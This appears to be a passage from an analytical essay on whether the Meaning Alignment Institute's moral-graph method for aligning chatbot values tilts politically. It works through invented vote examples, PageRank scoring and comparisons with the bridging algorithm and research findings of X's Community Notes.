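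The evidence for a push is therefore stronger for the stories than for the interview. The published story is plainly one-sided, but it is unclear how it affected voters or how many of the other stories favour liberal ideas of maturity. Researchers could investigate the second question without recruiting another crowd, because GPT-4's prompts are public. They could give the original values cards to several models, have each model choose the wiser value in each pair, and ask liberal and conservative raters to classify the directions it chose. If the models nearly always moved away from discipline and obedience, the lean towards liberal values would have existed before anyone voted.

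## How the counting rule can turn a partisan difference into a one-way result

The moral graph could lean liberal even with balanced stories and equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. The researchers have to decide from a spread of answers whether to draw an arrow. If most liberals favour one direction and conservatives are divided, the liberals' answers determine which way the arrow points.

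### From votes to edges

Klingefjord and colleagues create an edge when a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the same trial describes a stricter procedure. The researchers threw out an edge if "a substantial minority" thought it should point the other way, or if the answers had high entropy, meaning they were spread widely across the four options.

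Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of voters who gave each answer. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if the four answers are equally common. If 65% see an increase in wisdom, 20% see an unrelated concern, 5% see a decrease and 10% are unsure, the entropy is about 1.4. If half see an increase and half see a decrease, the entropy is only 1, although the disagreement is sharper. A test of entropy alone would therefore miss even splits between opposite answers.

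Neither the paper nor the report gives a numerical cutoff for a substantial minority or for too much entropy. The institute refers readers to its code for the details.

A conservative who thinks discipline and curiosity are both good, and that neither replaces the other, can answer that they are unrelated. That answer doesn't count as a vote for the opposite direction, so only the entropy test could exclude the edge. The institute doesn't report how many pairs it dropped because answers were scattered, so voters may have rejected the comparison itself more often than they disputed its direction.

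### An invented vote

In this invented example, half the voters are liberal and half are conservative. They judge a move from respecting authority (a binding value) to caring for people who suffer (an individualizing one). If 80% of liberals and 50% of conservatives say the person has become wiser, overall agreement is 65% and the edge passes. If 15% of liberals and 50% of conservatives say the same of the reverse move, overall agreement is 32.5% and that edge fails.

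The conservatives in this example split evenly both times, as one might expect of people who give the two kinds of value about equal weight. Their votes cancel out, so the liberals' votes decide the result.

Recruiting more conservatives wouldn't change the one-way result. Even if liberals made up only 10% of the voters, 53% would approve of the first move and 46.5% of the reverse. The pattern would also appear in a small sample. With 20 voters drawn at random, roughly the number per candidate edge in the trial, the first move would win a majority about 88% of the time and the reverse about 3%.

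The result depends on how many conservatives accept the move toward care. In a crowd with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, an edge forms only if more than 20% of conservatives accept it, because at 20% approval among all voters is exactly 50%. The reverse move would need more than 85% of conservatives. If 30% of conservatives accept the move toward care, an edge forms as long as conservatives make up less than 60% of the voters.

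A one-way result therefore requires conservatives to be divided. If they mostly opposed moves toward care, the usual result would be deadlock. The Portuguese conservatives in Costa and Moreira's study put the binding foundations first, and a crowd like that would leave many pairs without an edge. The trial had few disputes over direction, so its conservatives probably didn't vote this way often.

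The institute's extra tests could also block the invented edge. Suppose that 30% of the conservatives and 4% of the liberals see the move toward care as a loss of wisdom, and everyone else who withholds approval chooses one of the other two answers. Then 17% of all voters think the edge points the wrong way, so it would pass a threshold of 20% but fail one of 15%.

The counting rule favors whichever side is more united, and on some questions that could be conservatives. For example, people on the left and right both value rewarding contributions, but the left also gives a lot of weight to equality. If a character in a story moves from sharing everything equally to rewarding those who did the work, liberals might split evenly while 80% of conservatives approve. The edge would pass, and the graph would lean right on that question.

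### Requiring a majority in each party

One remedy is to accept an edge only if a majority of each party approves. In the invented vote, the edge from authority to care would then fail, because 50% of conservatives isn't a majority. The table, also invented, adds two moves that start from a selfish value, such as always getting one's own way.

| Move | Liberals who approve | Conservatives who approve | All voters | Passes with an overall majority? | Passes with a majority in each party? |
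|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to care | 80% | 50% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Care to authority | 15% | 50% | 32.5% | No | No |
| Selfishness to care | 90% | 80% | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Selfishness to authority | 45% | 85% | 65% | Yes | No |

The remedy stops liberal votes from putting care above authority when conservatives are divided. But it also removes the one edge toward authority that the whole crowd had accepted, so the only remaining upgrade leads to care.

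A one-way result is likely whenever both parties hold one kind of value strongly and only one party holds the other kind strongly. Each party can veto a move, but liberals would veto moves toward loyalty, authority and purity more often than conservatives would veto moves toward care and fairness. Loyalty, authority and purity would win mainly where liberals share those values.

How often this would matter is uncertain. In the national survey, liberals rated the relevance of authority slightly above the middle of the scale, so more than 45% of them might well prefer respect for one's elders to selfishness. If 55% did, the last edge in the table would pass under either rule. The remedy would do nothing about pairs that both parties judge alike or stories that favour one direction.

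### How rank builds along a chain

PageRank, which picks the winning value in each context, gives every value a score that depends on the scores of the values it has beaten. With N values and a damping factor d, usually 0.85, the score of a value is

(1 − d)/N + d × Σ (score of each value with an edge to it ÷ number of edges leaving that value).

Take a graph with only three values, in which an edge runs from obeying one's elders to finding mentors and another runs from finding mentors to thinking critically. Each value starts with 0.15/3, or .05. Obedience has no incoming edge and stays at .05. Mentors score .05 + 0.85 × .05 = .0925, and critical thinking scores .05 + 0.85 × .0925, or about .129. (The full algorithm also shares out the score of the last value, which has no outgoing edge, but this calculation ignores that.)

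Mentors and critical thinking have each beaten one other value, but critical thinking scores nearly 40% higher because of the values further back in its chain. In the plain version of the algorithm, the size of the majority makes no difference, so an edge that 51% of voters support passes on as much of the score as one that 95% support.

Small partisan differences can therefore add up. Suppose 80% of liberals and 50% of conservatives accept each step, and a person's answer on one step is unrelated to their answer on the other. Then 64% of liberals but only 25% of conservatives accept both steps, which is 44.5% of all voters. Critical thinking would rank first even though most voters wouldn't accept both steps. The real figure would probably be higher, since people who accept the first step are more likely to accept the second, but it couldn't exceed 65%.

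In its August 2023 plan, the institute argued that votes can carry up a chain because if Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, she has also endorsed Betty's judgement on the subject. But Alice may have liked one thing about Betty's value and might be appalled by the value Betty admires in turn. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume votes carry over this way. They think the assumption holds for at least one step, because 89% of participants accepted where their own value had ended up, and they call for more research.

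The plan also let the developers set how far up a chain to go to find a winning value. A high setting would favour values near the end of the chain, while a low one would keep the result closer to people's direct votes. The institute wondered whether the public would see the method as favouring certain groups, and suggested a more cautious setting could ease the concern.

In the trial, the choice of counting method affected the rank of at least one politically interesting value. "Informed Autonomy", a value about making one's own choice, rose under PageRank in the abortion scenario but slipped slightly when Klingefjord and colleagues ranked values by direct votes instead. Its rise under PageRank may still reflect expertise, as they believe.

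Long chains probably have a limited effect in the trial's graph, because the researchers ranked values separately for each context and 100 edges spread over many contexts leave few long paths.

### Whether an open question is neutral

There is a good case for counting agreement, even if the result leans one way. People who share a chatbot need some way to decide how it should behave, and choosing a value that most of them consider an improvement respects them more than letting the company pick one by itself. On this view, it isn't unfair to conservatives if the shared values are mostly about care, since conservatives hold those values too. For the same reason, a public school in a religiously mixed town might teach kindness and leave out the sacraments, even though nobody has judged the sacraments unwise.

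Disputed pairs also stay unresolved, so the graph would not fully determine how a model trained on it handles them. For conflicts that one group must lose, Klingefjord and colleagues recommend separate, personalised models or an ordinary vote. A conservative whose value lost a disputed comparison would therefore be no worse off.

But under PageRank, leaving out an edge is less neutral than it seems. Suppose liberals block every upgrade toward respect for one's elders. Nobody has shown that this value is less wise than any other, and no edge leads away from it. In a three-value graph, it would still score only .05, while a value that had beaten a single rival would score .0925. When the developers look for the winning value in that context, they will choose the one with the incoming edge, and respect for one's elders will lose even though the question of which value is wiser is still open.

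Leaving the choice to the model has a similar problem. If the graph gives a model no guidance, its behaviour will depend on the rest of its training, and many language models have leaned left. Developers could reduce both problems by ranking only values that voters had compared, and by having the model present both sides of any pair the graph leaves open.

### Polis, Community Notes and agreement across camps

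Other systems look for agreement between people who usually disagree, which is called bridging. Pol.is groups participants by their voting patterns and can highlight statements with support in every group. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this tends to reward vague statements. Their example, from a public consultation on rules for Anthropic's model Claude, is an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Few people in any party would vote against that, and it gives a model almost no guidance.

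The institute calls its graph "a bridging result, but without any bridging math" because the researchers gave no extra weight to agreement between Republicans and Democrats. Community Notes data, which the social network X publishes, make it easier to judge whether a bridging formula would have produced a more balanced graph.

On Community Notes, users write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the system before and after X, then called Twitter, changed its counting rule in early 2022. Under the old rule, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, a much stricter threshold than the simple majority in the moral graph paper. In the invented table, only the move from selfishness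 to care would meet it.

The new rule uses a formula to predict how user u will rate note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how readily this user rates notes as helpful, and i_n is the helpfulness of the note itself. The last term is the match between the user's position and the note's position, which the algorithm estimates from past ratings without any data on party affiliation. If only one camp likes a note, the match explains its popularity and i_n stays low. X shows a note to the public when i_n reaches 0.40.

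In a moral graph, this formula would adjust for people who approve of nearly everything, as conservatives tended to do in Lee and Feldman's study of the true self. It would also correct for unequal numbers of liberals and conservatives. In the invented vote, the approval rates of 80% and 50% give a shared rate of 65%, with each side 15 points away from it. If 90% of the voters were liberals, a simple count would show 77% approval, but the formula would still put the shared rate at 65% (leaving aside the penalties that the real version uses to keep its estimates small).

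However, the formula doesn't remove the tilt that comes from one side being more united. The reverse move still has a shared part of 32.5%. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, this kind of bridging gives the same answer as a simple count. Raising the threshold would block both moves, but no threshold would allow the move toward authority while blocking the move toward care.

The change coincided with less partisan behaviour on Community Notes. Bertani and colleagues analysed 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors and found that both became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people who had rated notes in both periods. Negative relationships between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but they followed camp lines less closely. A banner had told contributors that a note now needed support from people who had sometimes disagreed in the past. Other changes on X could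 have contributed to the result, but participants in a moral graph might also vote differently if they knew that an upgrade needed support from both parties.

However, the new rule left more notes undecided. Independent raters rated the later notes somewhat better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Things are most often left undecided where people disagree most. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud easily win support across camps, while notes about elections and Gaza win little. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, even accurate notes are less likely to reach helpful status when the subject is polarising. A moral graph built this way might produce many recommendations about homework but very few about abortion.

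The method also depends on finding the right camps. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) points out that X developed the system in the United States, where a single left–right dimension describes political disagreement well. The institute wants to build a worldwide moral graph, which would have to bridge other divisions too.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on partisan results. The researchers examined 218,382 notes that users proposed on posts by Republicans and Democrats between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans' posts received about 60% of all the proposed notes, but 70% of those that won enough support across camps to count as helpful, or 2.3 times as many as Democrats' posts. After the researchers accounted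 for topic and account features such as follower count, the odds of a note being rated helpful were still 63% higher if the post was by a Republican. *Request a Note* (2025) found a similar asymmetry among posts for which users had requested a note.

A rule that requires agreement across camps can therefore produce a very uneven result. Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading posts than Democrats. They found no surplus of Republicans on X that would explain the partisan gap in notes. They also argue that a surplus of Democrats among the raters can't explain it, because the bridging formula should have shrunk the effect of that surplus, yet the gap was wider among notes rated helpful than among all proposed notes.

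Their argument deals better with a difference in the number of raters on each side than with a difference in how united each side is. If Republican raters were more willing than Democratic raters to accept corrections of their own side, notes on Republicans' posts would win cross-camp support more often, even if both parties misled people equally. This could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because earlier studies that used fact-checkers' judgements also found more misinformation among Republicans.

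A system can produce uneven results without losing credibility with the side that loses more often. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* compared notes with simple warnings from expert fact-checkers. For misleading posts that suited the reader's politics, showing a note instead of a warning raised how misleading the post seemed by 4.5 percentage points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Biden supporters.

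Community Notes, though, give reasons and often sources that a sceptical reader can check, and researchers can compare the crowd's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. A moral graph's judgement that curiosity is wiser than discipline has no comparable outside check. If a moral graph turned out as uneven as Community Notes, the votes alone couldn't show whether one party had wiser values or was just more united.
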